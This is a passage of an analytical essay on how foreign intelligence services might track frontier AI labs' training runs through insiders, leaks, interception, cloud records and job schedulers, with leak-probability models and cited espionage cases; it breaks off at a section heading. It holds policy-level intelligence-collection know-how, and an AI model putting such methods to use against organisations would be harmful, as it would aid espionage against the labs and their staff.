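Ding appears to have wanted to get rich. Thomas Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that many other people who work on AI may have less familiar motives. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, published the article as his own opinion in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He accepts the traditional motives of money, ideology, compromise (meaning that someone has a hold over the source) and ego. But he thinks many potential sources are conflicted about their work, because they don't know how dangerous AI will become or what it will do to institutions such as work and personal relationships. He writes that some of them consider the contest between the United States and China trivial compared with the danger AI poses to human existence.

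Fear of the technology seems a plausible motive for an insider to talk, and it would affect what they chose to tell. A fearful employee would probably volunteer an alarming test result before a list of chip allocations. Such a source would therefore be more useful for learning how significant a training run is than where or when it takes place.

It is much less clear whether fear would lead many people to a foreign intelligence service. Mulligan mainly argues about what intelligence services should do and gives no figures on how AI workers behave. In the public examples, Coxon instead took his fears to the press, and Liu kept working because he thought that if he slacked off or even sabotaged training at DeepSeek, other companies would build the same models anyway. Liu also trusts neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so his unease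 about the race gives him little reason to help the American side. But both Coxon and Liu chose to speak in public, which anyone who had chosen espionage would be careful to avoid.

Intelligence officers in the field know to report anything about terrorism or the Chinese military, but for specialized subjects they rely on headquarters to send lists of what it wants to know. Mulligan also argues that this system is too slow and too reactive for AI, because an officer who hasn't received the relevant request will not recognize or report something important they happen to hear.

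He says AI makes this worse because much of the information comes in unfamiliar jargon and the range of valuable subjects is enormous. His examples include chip supply chains, evasion of export controls, model security, frontier model performance, and incidents in which developers lose control of an AI system. Training schedules and the locations of training runs are not among them.

Suppose an officer hears an engineer at the invented lab complain that "the RL job took over the pre-training pool". The engineer means that a reinforcement learning run has taken over the 36,000 pre-training chips at Site A, which shows which run the lab values most. This would be the lab's most important event of the month, but an officer with no background in AI would mistake the remark for a complaint about an office dispute.

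Mulligan wants every officer to learn the basic concepts and vocabulary, and considers this more important than having a few experts in the field. Headquarters can supply the deeper knowledge. That should work for information that stays useful, such as a chip design, but less well for a schedule, which may change while a specialist is still working out what the message means.

The recognition problem is probably smaller for a service that already has a source inside a lab, since it will have told its officer what to ask about. It matters more for chance remarks and for sources recruited for some other purpose. Mulligan's argument gives reason to expect that governments overlook some of what they hear, but he doesn't show how often this happens, and he left the CIA well before the current generation of AI models.

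### How far foreign spies have penetrated the labs

Coxon said in October 2026 that he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Malayalam-language news outlet Mathrubhumi. He has worked at both companies, but as a researcher, and research posts don't normally come with access to counterintelligence files, so his figure is best understood as an informed guess. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) notes that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, which removes one financial reason to exaggerate but also means he wasn't there long.

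It is also a less dramatic guess than it sounds. If each of n employees has an independent probability p of being a spy, the probability that the company has at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In a hypothetical company of 5,000 people, the probability that at least one is a spy reaches 90% when each employee has about a 0.046% chance of being one, or one in 2,170. Now suppose that 50 of the 5,000 know the important facts about a given training run. At the same rate, the probability that at least one of those 50 is a spy is only about 2%. An intelligence service would try to recruit people who know those facts, so the true figure should be higher. Still, even if a lab has spies in it, a rival government may not be able to follow its training runs.

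Former officials share Coxon's general worry. At the July 2026 House hearing, they said US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, Defense One reported. The companies describe attempts more readily than successes. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its stock market filing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed groups or competitors could put pressure on existing staff. However, a company about to sell shares has good legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, and a person who applies under a false name may only want the salary.

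Fewer cases have reached court. Prosecutors have charged the OpenAI engineer over the recorder in the conference room, but a charge is only an accusation. Constantin also mentions a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data analytics company. If the charge is true, an outsider was targeting staff.

Court cases have shown that insiders steal technology. Besides Ding, there is Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a research and development company in the Los Angeles area, including trade secrets on technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. His case did not involve AI, but it shows that an insider can take thousands of files from a company doing sensitive government work.

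It is hard to prove that a state was behind a theft from an AI lab. An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, but Chhabria has since overturned it. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, prosecutors usually prove intent to benefit a foreign government through communications, payments or a documented relationship. A competent intelligence service would try to keep investigators from finding any of these.

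The shortage of proven cases therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a proven public case by now if foreign spies had penetrated the labs, and no chance if they hadn't. Having no such case would then lower Coxon's 90% estimate to about 88%, and an initial estimate of 50% to about 44%. Some foreign government has probably had a source in a leading lab, but there is no public evidence that such a source has reported when or where a model was training.

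### Suspicion by nationality

Claims of this kind tend to cast suspicion on people who have done nothing. The arrest at OpenAI involved one employee, but Sexton (2026) then asked about foreign workers in general in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*

At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported. In an earlier case from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage, a federal judge acquitted Professor Anming Hu of every charge in 2021, according to LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021).

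Nationality is also a poor way to find a spy. Suppose a lab of 5,000 people employs 1,000 from one country, and two of them are spying for its government. Suspecting the whole group would be wrong about 998 of them. It would also miss anyone from elsewhere who was spying for money or out of the fears that Mulligan describes.

A government can put more pressure on someone whose parents live within its reach, so some employees are likely to face threats that their colleagues don't. But they are unlikely to report those threats to their lab if they expect to lose their jobs for it. Rules based on conduct and circumstances avoid some of this problem. Google, for example, automatically limits network access for employees who travel to certain countries, including China, whatever passport they hold.

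Treating staff as likely spies can also create sources for rival labs. A Chinese researcher who leaves an American lab because of colleagues' suspicion may well take a job at a lab in China, bringing years of experience, a grievance and a fairly recent idea of what their former employer was training.

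## How many people must know, and how labs reduce that number

A lab may do better to limit how many employees know a secret than to guess which of them are spies, because it will mostly guess wrong. The finishing date of a training run is safer if 50 people know it than if 500 do. How much safer depends on how often people disclose secrets, which nobody has measured for AI labs.

### How many people work on a frontier model

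Developers often name a model's contributors in its technical report. Baker and colleagues counted the names in three of these reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds counts for several other models, and Google gives its own total in the *Gemini 2.5* report (2025).

| Model | Developer | People | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287 | Named contributors, 85 of them "core" |
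| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 | Named contributors, 222 of them "core" |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254 | Named contributors, 712 of them "core" |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google DeepMind | 1,135 | Contributors |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 | Contributors |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 | Contributors |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | Over 3,000 | Researchers, engineers and operations staff |

Each developer decides whom to credit, so differences between companies' totals don't mean much. Even counts of the same list can differ. The draft treaty's notes give 559 authors for Llama 3, 30 more than Baker and colleagues found. Anthropic and xAI publish too little detail for anyone to count.

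The lists probably leave out many people who could reveal something. Baker and colleagues mention the workers who build and maintain data centers, suppliers' employees, and the developer's own product staff. OpenAI's GPT-4 report thanks Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure but doesn't seem to name that division's staff.

Contributor lists also include people who may know very little about the training run. Someone who cleaned a dataset, for example, may never have heard which site would use it or when. A contributor count therefore roughly indicates a project's size, but more or fewer people could know any particular fact.

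That number also depends on what the lab is hiding. The purpose of a run is easier to hide than a whole cluster because fewer people must know about it. Baker and colleagues list who would know about different violations of an AI agreement. If a developer lies about the purpose of a declared run, the researchers on it and the officials who ordered the lie would know. If it hides a run on a known cluster, the cluster's managers would probably know too. Hiding a whole cluster also involves builders, chip and power suppliers, security guards, and finance and legal staff.

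### The chance that somebody talks

The formula applied earlier to Coxon's guess about spies also gives the chance of a disclosure, if n is now the number of people who know a secret and p the independent probability that each of them discloses it in a given year:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.5%, or one person in 200, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 22% for 50 people, 78% for 300 and 99.8% for 1,250. On that assumption, a lab the size of the first Gemini team could keep almost no secrets for a year.

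But the 0.5% is only an assumption, and the one well-known attempt to estimate such a rate came out far lower. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon fall apart. He used this model, in which N is the number of conspirators and t the time in years:

L = 1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

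L is the probability that someone inside has exposed the secret by time t. Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed, involved 30,000 people over six years, which gave a p of 4.09 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, gave almost the same figure. The FBI's use of unsound forensic methods, with 500 people over six years, gave 245 in a million.

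The table puts these rates into the simple formula for one year.

| People who know | p = 0.5% | Grimes's highest rate | Grimes's lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 300 | 78% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 1,250 | 99.8% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | Practically certain | 52% | 1.2% |

Grimes calculates that, at his lowest leak rate, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. That is almost exactly the number of people who contributed to the first Gemini. Although his paper is about why big conspiracies fail, it implies that an AI lab could comfortably keep a secret, because a lab has far fewer people than the 411,000 he assigns to a faked Moon landing.

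His lowest rate is almost certainly too low, because he deliberately counted the NSA's whole staff as knowing about PRISM. He thought the true number was probably much smaller, but he wanted to give conspirators every advantage. PRISM and the FBI scandal both lasted six years in his data, so the sixtyfold gap between their rates comes entirely from the headcounts. If only 500 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the two rates would be identical. PRISM's rate would reach 0.5% only if about 25 people had known, so 0.5% looks high as a rate of public exposure.

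Grimes also drew only on secrets that came out. Secrets that are still kept can't be counted, but including them would lower the rate. He accepts that this may bias his estimate but thinks his generous assumptions elsewhere more than offset it. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), reuses the earlier rate, so it adds no new evidence about p.

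The model also has an odd ceiling. L can't exceed 63% in the first year, however many people know, because φ can't exceed 1. With p at 0.5% and 1,250 people, Grimes's version gives 63%, while the simple formula gives 99.8%. At his lowest rate, the two barely differ for groups the size of a lab. Grimes's published correction (2016) fixed a separate error that affected groups whose size changes, and did not change his conclusions for groups of constant size.

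A training run doesn't have to stay secret for a full year, though. For the 58-day run in the earlier example, even the pessimistic rate of 0.5% implies only a 21% chance of a disclosure before the run ends if 300 people know, and a 4% chance if 50 do.

### Telling the public and telling one foreign service

Grimes's rates describe secrets that became public, mostly because someone such as Snowden wanted to publicize them. A foreign intelligence service needs only a private disclosure, which may stay hidden from everyone else for decades, so a lab can't infer from a lack of press reports that its rivals know nothing. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, described the atomic bomb's design to the Soviets before the American public learned about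 the bomb in August 1945.

It isn't clear whether p should be higher or lower for a foreign service than for the public. Many people who would tell a journalist about wrongdoing would never help a foreign government, and no one would feel morally obliged to reveal a finishing date. But an intelligence service looks for people who will talk, whereas Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders. The service can also use careless remarks that no newspaper would print. A determined service probably does better than Grimes's lowest rate, but there is no good evidence for any particular number.

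The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because layoffs or a dispute over safety can make a whole team more willing to talk at the same time. Suppose p is 0.1% in nine years out of ten and 4.1% in the tenth, which still averages 0.5%. For 300 people, the chance of a disclosure in a random year falls from 78% to about 33%. But in the bad year at least one disclosure is practically certain, and there would probably be about a dozen. A lab's good record may therefore mean only that it hasn't had a bad year yet.

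The value of p also varies from person to person. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that over 90% of the whistleblowers in its sample were insiders, and that roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. The sample covers only 30 public whistleblowers, so the pattern may not hold for spies. If it does, a lab will gain less from taking junior staff off the list than the formula suggests, because the people who must stay on it are more likely to talk.

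The model is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for predicting leaks. The result depends almost entirely on the number of people who know (n) multiplied by each person's chance of leaking (p). If p is 0.5%, cutting a list from 300 people to 150 lowers the risk of a leak from 78% to 53%. Halving p would have the same effect.

### What RAND's experts worried about

The fullest study of how labs could do either is RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which looks at how to protect the techniques and know-how behind AI models, as opposed to the weights. The researchers consulted 20 experts in AI and security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They identified 44 ways an adversary could get hold of such knowledge, and the experts judged how feasible these would be for five classes of adversary. The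 classes range from a lone amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state that puts a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion into one operation over several years.

The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, planted job applicants, former employees and casual conversation. They thought such threats were highly feasible for adversaries in all five classes, including amateurs. Much of the danger came from employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or party, which no software can prevent.

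These are the judgments of 20 experts and don't measure how often any of this happens. The experts' backgrounds affected some of their answers. Several from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against a state. But the experts agreed overwhelmingly about insiders.

RAND sets out five security levels, one for each class of adversary. The first two amount to good ordinary practice, and the third adds formal classification of documents and a program to detect insider threats. A lab needs the fourth to stop most routine operations by the leading state agencies, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year. RAND says only that someone could "plausibly" claim the fifth would stop a top state's highest-priority operations.

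### Compartments and what they cost

RAND's levels use compartmentalization, dividing information so that each person knows only the part their work requires. At the second level, this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. At the third, each compartment has a list of authorized people, software that enforces the list, and often a codeword. The fourth adds encryption between compartments, so that a planted employee could reach only one area of research. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

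If 300 people all know a training run's importance, site and finishing date, and each has a 0.5% chance of disclosing all three within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 78%. If the lab instead splits them into three groups of 100 and tells each group only one of the facts, the chance that at least one fact gets out is still 78%. But the chance that any given group leaks is 39%, so the chance that all three do is only 6%.

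In practice, somebody has to coordinate the work. If ten more people know everything, the chance that a rival learns all three facts rises to about 11%. Those ten then account for nearly half of the remaining risk, and a competent intelligence service would concentrate on them. Compartments also help only when the facts are useless separately. They do much less to hinder a rival that already knows the site from satellite pictures and wants only the date.

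These restrictions stop people who need to talk to each other from doing so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, which the fifth level's rule on the most sensitive compartments makes difficult. They expect the third level to cause noticeable friction, and the fourth and fifth to change how a lab operates. The fifth may require staff to live on site. The experts mostly agreed on how much protection such measures would provide and how much of a burden they would be, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the burden.

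Secrecy can also delay a lab's work. Before the invented lab could move 36,000 chips to its better run, people who understood the surprising test result had to talk to people who controlled the chips. If permission to share the result had taken another week, the better run would have stayed on its 12,000 chips that week and finished almost five days later. A lab in a close race might prefer the risk of a leak to that kind of delay.

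### Why a date is easier to carry out than a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A site name or a date is even smaller. Specifying one day in the coming year takes about nine bits, and specifying one of fifty sites takes six, while the checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes about 112 trillion. Limits on how much data can leave a building are a serious obstacle to stealing the checkpoint, but they don't stop someone from passing on a date from memory.

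Someone who half understands a new training technique may leave out the detail that makes it work, and the listener needs some expertise to notice. Anyone can correctly repeat a date such as "the middle of May", and more people have an ordinary reason to know it, including the manager who plans the launch and the technician who can't take leave that week.

Codewords help a little here. A training run's finishing date needs protection only until the run ends, so it may make sense for a lab to impose strict rules on a few dozen people for two months, even if it would never accept those rules permanently for its whole research staff.

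### What labs and governments do now

American labs have started to restrict access within their own offices. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times investigation from November 2026, reports that OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that its private meeting rooms have different access rules from its public ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures reduce the number of employees who might see a screen or overhear a conversation, but they don't limit what the cloud provider knows.

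The labs are also hiring former spies and people who used to catch spies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and the company says it vets personnel strictly. All of this comes from the companies or from people familiar with their plans, so it shows what the labs are trying to do but is little evidence of how well it works.

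AI Frontiers reports that a standard US government background check can take months or even years, and that many checks could be impossible to complete because, by some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the outlet that engineers would join a startup rather than live somewhere remote for security reasons. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier study of model weights, replied that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. That is persuasive for weights, because most employees never need to read them, but less so for schedules, which people all over a company use to plan their work.

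Since Snowden's leaks, the NSA has required two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks. This makes it harder for one insider to copy a file, but it doesn't stop anyone from disclosing a training date they remember.

China relies more on controlling travel. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad (cited in 吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, on the Taiwanese site Newtalk). In September, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, also on Newtalk, notes that this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every family. The list of restricted people will grow, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

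New national exit rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people who break the rules on importing and exporting technology. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes a political scientist who thinks the exit rules' vague terms give Beijing broad authority. 吳 treats the exit rules as the legal basis for the tighter controls. But as 黃 describes the provision, it concerns people who have violated the technology rules, and an executive's family members have not done so by going on holiday. The approvals may therefore rest on informal pressure as much as on law.

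Travel controls affect p but not n. The same people still know about a run, but they have fewer chances to meet a foreign officer or to stay abroad for good. Relatives at home also give the state a hold over anyone who does travel. The controls may backfire in the long run. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. Those people would know little about current runs when they left. The controls do nothing about a source who never leaves China, or about a foreign service that reads the company's messages.

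### Automation and the number who must know

As AI systems take over research, a lab may need fewer people on a training run. Baker and colleagues expect that this could weaken efforts to verify an agreement through a developer's staff. They also expect developers to still need leaders, staff who build and maintain data centers, and people who oversee the AI systems. Published contributor lists have not shrunk so far, and OpenAI's grew by nearly two-thirds between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The newest counts here are from 2025.

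Automation would protect some facts about a training run more than others. Suppose 200 researchers, 60 infrastructure engineers and 40 executives and planners work on a run. The researchers and executives know why it matters, and the engineers and executives know where it takes place. AI systems then replace 180 of the researchers. With p at 0.5%, the yearly chance that someone discloses the run's importance falls from 70% to 26%. The chance that someone discloses its location stays at 39%, because the researchers who were replaced never knew it.

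Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase may reveal material from one compartment to an employee in another. For example, a lab could have 50 people who need to know about a training run and 2,000 who could find out by asking the assistant. Fixing this means restricting what each assistant can read, which would make it less useful for research that draws on several areas.

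Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them, so that AI whistleblowers would partly replace human ones. A developer determined to cheat could remove this behavior, but at least one person would have to do it and would know about the change. Without such an agreement, rivals will find fully automated AI research especially hard to follow through human sources, because it removes most of the researchers who could have reported that it had begun. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter this development more than any other.

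## Intercepted communications and intrusions into clouds, schedulers and lab networks

A lab that hands most of its research to AI systems has fewer potential human sources, but it may leave more for an intruder to read. AI systems that work in teams write messages to each other and log what they tried, and the scheduler still has to assign chips to every experiment. Interception and network intrusion could therefore remain useful after human sources are no longer available. What a spy learns depends on where they gain access.

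| Access | Significance | Place | Timing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheard or intercepted talk | Often explains it | Speakers seldom name a site they all know | Target dates, and worries about missing them | Much of the meaning goes unsaid |
| Patterns of communication | Hints at most | May link a team to a site | Roughly when something changed | What changed |
| Internal chat and documents | Usually the fullest explanation | Engineers' discussions may name sites | Many dates, some of them superseded | Which version is current |
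| Cloud provider's customer records | Only the size and cost of the order | The site | When the reservation starts and ends | What the chips are computing |
| Job scheduler | Priority, often without a reason | The exact chips | Start time, and often progress | What a code name refers to |
| Outside suppliers | Very little | One site or component | Delivery and handover dates | Everything outside the contract |

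### Overheard and intercepted talk

An eavesdropper can learn from a few minutes of conversation between a lab's leaders why one training run matters more than another, because people say things aloud that they would never put in a planning document. But they also leave out what everyone in the room already knows. If an executive asks whether "the big one" will finish before the board meets, the eavesdropper learns that the run is important and may be late, but needs other information to work out which run it is, where it is running and when the board meets.

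The audio recorder found at OpenAI is the best-documented attempt to eavesdrop on a leading lab. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) identifies the accused engineer as Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked there since July 2025. OpenAI staff found the device on about September 30, 2026, in an executive conference room he was not authorized to use, and concluded that it had been there for about two days. According to the complaint, meetings in that room often covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. Leaders discussing those subjects could easily mention which training run they were counting on and when they needed it.

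Nobody has publicly established who wanted the recordings. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, according to Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They also say a Saudi military official booked and paid for the one-way ticket on which his wife and son left the United States the day after his arrest. But as of October 19 they had not said what he meant to do with the recordings. They had charged him with illegal interception, which doesn't require a link to a foreign government. His lawyers say he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. The contacts are consistent with either a government operation or an employee collecting material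 for his next job.

A November court filing broadened the allegations. Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary of reporting by the New York Times and Bloomberg, mentions dozens of recorded meetings, many containing possible trade secrets. Topics included customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also say Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. This goes further than OpenAI's October statement that it had found no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, though the files may have been of another kind.

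In October it was unclear whether the device had captured anything, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026). A recorder that spent two days in one room is unlikely to have recorded dozens of meetings, so most of the recordings probably came from somewhere else. The subjects reported so far do not include training schedules or cluster locations, but only a short description of the recordings is public. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the court has since released Alfozan and that prosecutors want a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

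### Patterns without content

Encryption can hide what people say but usually not the fact that they are talking. A phone company's records show who called whom, when, for how long and roughly from where. An analyst with only these records can notice that a lab's infrastructure engineers have started calling a power contractor every day, or that several of the engineers' phones have spent the week near the same data center.

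Different events can produce similar patterns of communication. Suppose a lab launches four large training runs and has 20 serious outages a year, and each launch or outage sets off a surge of late-night calls between its engineers and its cloud provider. An analyst who treated every surge as a launch would be right only one time in six (4 out of 24). Now suppose the lab's finance staff join the calls before three of the four launches, to approve the spending, but during only one of the 20 outages. A surge that includes finance staff is then a launch three times out of four, although this test misses one launch a year.

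Even an analyst who correctly guessed that a lab was launching a training run would learn little about the run's importance, because engineers will call each other late at night whether it is the lab's most important run in years or a routine one to replace last year's model.

Communication patterns can still help reveal the timing of a training run, because they are hard to keep normal. A lab can forbid staff to mention a run's name or purpose, but engineers still have to contact each other when it breaks. An analyst with a few months of records would have a baseline and could notice a change the day it happened.

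Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked hacking group, has shown how much of this material a government can collect. By the end of 2024, the White House had said that the group had breached at least nine American telecom companies. The group took a very large number of call records, including those of many people around Washington. It obtained the content of calls and texts for far fewer people, apparently under 100, most of them in government or politics. It also copied information about wiretaps ordered by American courts, from which a foreign intelligence service could learn which of its people the FBI was watching.

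There is no public evidence that Salt Typhoon took a lab's run schedules or the locations of its clusters. Most of the content it is known to have collected came from political targets. If the call records it collected in bulk included those of lab employees, they might help show who works with whom, but lab staff mostly talk to each other over workplace chat, which the carrier sees only as encrypted traffic to a chat provider. Telecom access should reveal more about a lab's contacts with its contractors and its engineers' travel.

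### Chat, documents and email

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. The details came from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI.

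The thief could therefore read researchers' thoughts about their work but not see what any cluster was doing. Nothing published suggests that the stolen discussions included a training schedule or a cluster's location, though staff may well mention a run's progress in such a forum.

Chat also helps an intruder connect facts from different places. An engineer may write "job 4471 is the new flagship, please don't touch it", which links a job number in the scheduler to a project that researchers know by another name. A spy with a source in each team might need months to make the same link.

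The same archive contains many wrong dates. For example, planners may first schedule a run to end on May 12, then move the date to May 26 in a message three weeks later, while somebody in another thread says "early June, realistically". The original planning document is the least accurate of these sources, although it looks the most official. An intruder who copies everything once has to guess which date held, while one who keeps reading can watch the plan change. One-time theft is therefore a poor way to follow a schedule, though a very good way to learn how a lab works.

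This kind of text also accumulates in employees' accounts with AI assistants. An engineer who asks an assistant why a run keeps failing may explain the run in more detail than they would to a colleague, who already knows the background. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported that three researchers at the security firm Hacktron had taken over several OpenAI employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reached an internal code repository. The three were testing security and are not accused of stealing schedules or locations.

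Email outside the labs matters too. In 2023, intruders broke into mailboxes on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that reviewed major cyber incidents, linked them to China and reported in 2024 that they had compromised 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China, and the intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

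Raimondo's department administered the export controls on AI chips, so her mailbox could have contained useful information on where the government thought chips were going. The board did not report that the intruders had obtained any lab's run schedule or cluster locations. But the case shows a risk in proposals for governments to exchange data center locations and updates on what labs can do. Once officials hold this information, a spy can look for it in a ministry's email instead of a lab's network, and the ministry may be easier to get into.

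Some intruders target people who only discuss AI policy. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a group that the security firm Proofpoint calls TA419 and believes to be working for China. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. From July it used the names of two former American officials to invite experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages tried to obtain passwords or carried malicious files.

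The group approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint concluded that it was more interested in how the United States makes policy than in technology. There is no report that it obtained training schedules or cluster locations, which policy experts would rarely have. These experts might know how worried officials were about a particular lab. A rival government could use that to judge whether a training run mattered politically, but it would learn only what outsiders believed.

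Attackers have also targeted lab employees. Fortune (2024) reported that a suspected China-based group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff in 2024 but failed to get in.

### A cloud provider's customer records

A reservation record gives a customer's name, the number of chips, the site and the dates. It is probably the best document for finding where a lab that rents its chips does its work. It also stays useful for a long time, because a customer who has paid for two years at a site can't easily move.

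The record sets an upper limit on the size of a training run. Rearranging the formula for a run's length gives:

C_max = N × s × u × D

D is the length of the reservation in seconds, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. If a lab reserves the 50,000 chips of the earlier example for 90 days, it can do at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations on them. The lab could use the reservation for one run of 10^26 operations or for a hundred smaller runs.

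A spy who had the complete contract would still be uncertain by a month about when a training run would start and finish. A run of 10^26 operations would take 58 of the 90 days, so it could start on any of the first 32 and finish at any time between day 58 and day 90. The uncertainty grows if the lab uses several providers, since each provider's records cover only its own part of the run.

If billing and usage records show that the chips went from half busy to almost fully busy on day 20 and stayed there, a large job probably started then. But answering customers' queries can also keep chips busy, and a provider may have no reason to record which kind of work the chips are doing.

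No public evidence shows that a foreign service has taken an AI lab's reservation or usage records from a cloud provider. The Exchange Online case shows that a capable group can break into a service run by one of the biggest providers, but that group took email. Microsoft could not tell the board exactly how the intruders had obtained the means to get in. A provider in that position may also struggle to tell its other customers confidently what is safe.

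### Job schedulers

Someone who can read a cluster's scheduler sees the cluster's current state without having to infer it from contracts or conversation. A typical entry might list a job named "heron-3" with 36,000 chips, the highest priority, a start time and a 30-day limit. This establishes exactly where the job runs and when it starts.

The finishing date is uncertain because researchers often set a time limit longer than they expect to need, so that the scheduler doesn't stop the job early. A run with a 30-day limit might finish in 17. The training log would settle this, but it may be on another system. The name "heron-3" could refer to the next flagship model or to a test of new chips. High priority suggests that somebody important wants the result soon, perhaps because the model matters or because there is a demonstration coming up.

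Repeated access is much more informative than a single look because it shows which jobs keep growing while others lose their chips, and those jobs must matter to someone at the lab. Anyone who saw the hypothetical three-site lab's scheduler every day would have noticed at once when the lab moved its chips to the better run, even without knowing about the test result that prompted the move.

The closest public cases involve Ray, a popular open-source framework that distributes AI work across many machines. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray servers left exposed to the internet. The attackers could reach passwords, access keys and AI workloads, and many used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo described a second, larger wave in November 2025, in which attackers again took over exposed clusters for mining.

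Anyone who controlled one of those clusters could have seen which jobs were running on it. Oligo did not report that anyone had collected run schedules or cluster locations for intelligence purposes, and did not identify a frontier lab among the victims. A company that leaves its servers open to the internet is also likely to be less careful than a lab with a large security team. The Ray attacks are therefore only weak evidence that the clusters a rival government would most want to spy on are exposed, although they are good evidence that systems of this type can stay exposed for a long time.

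### Outside suppliers

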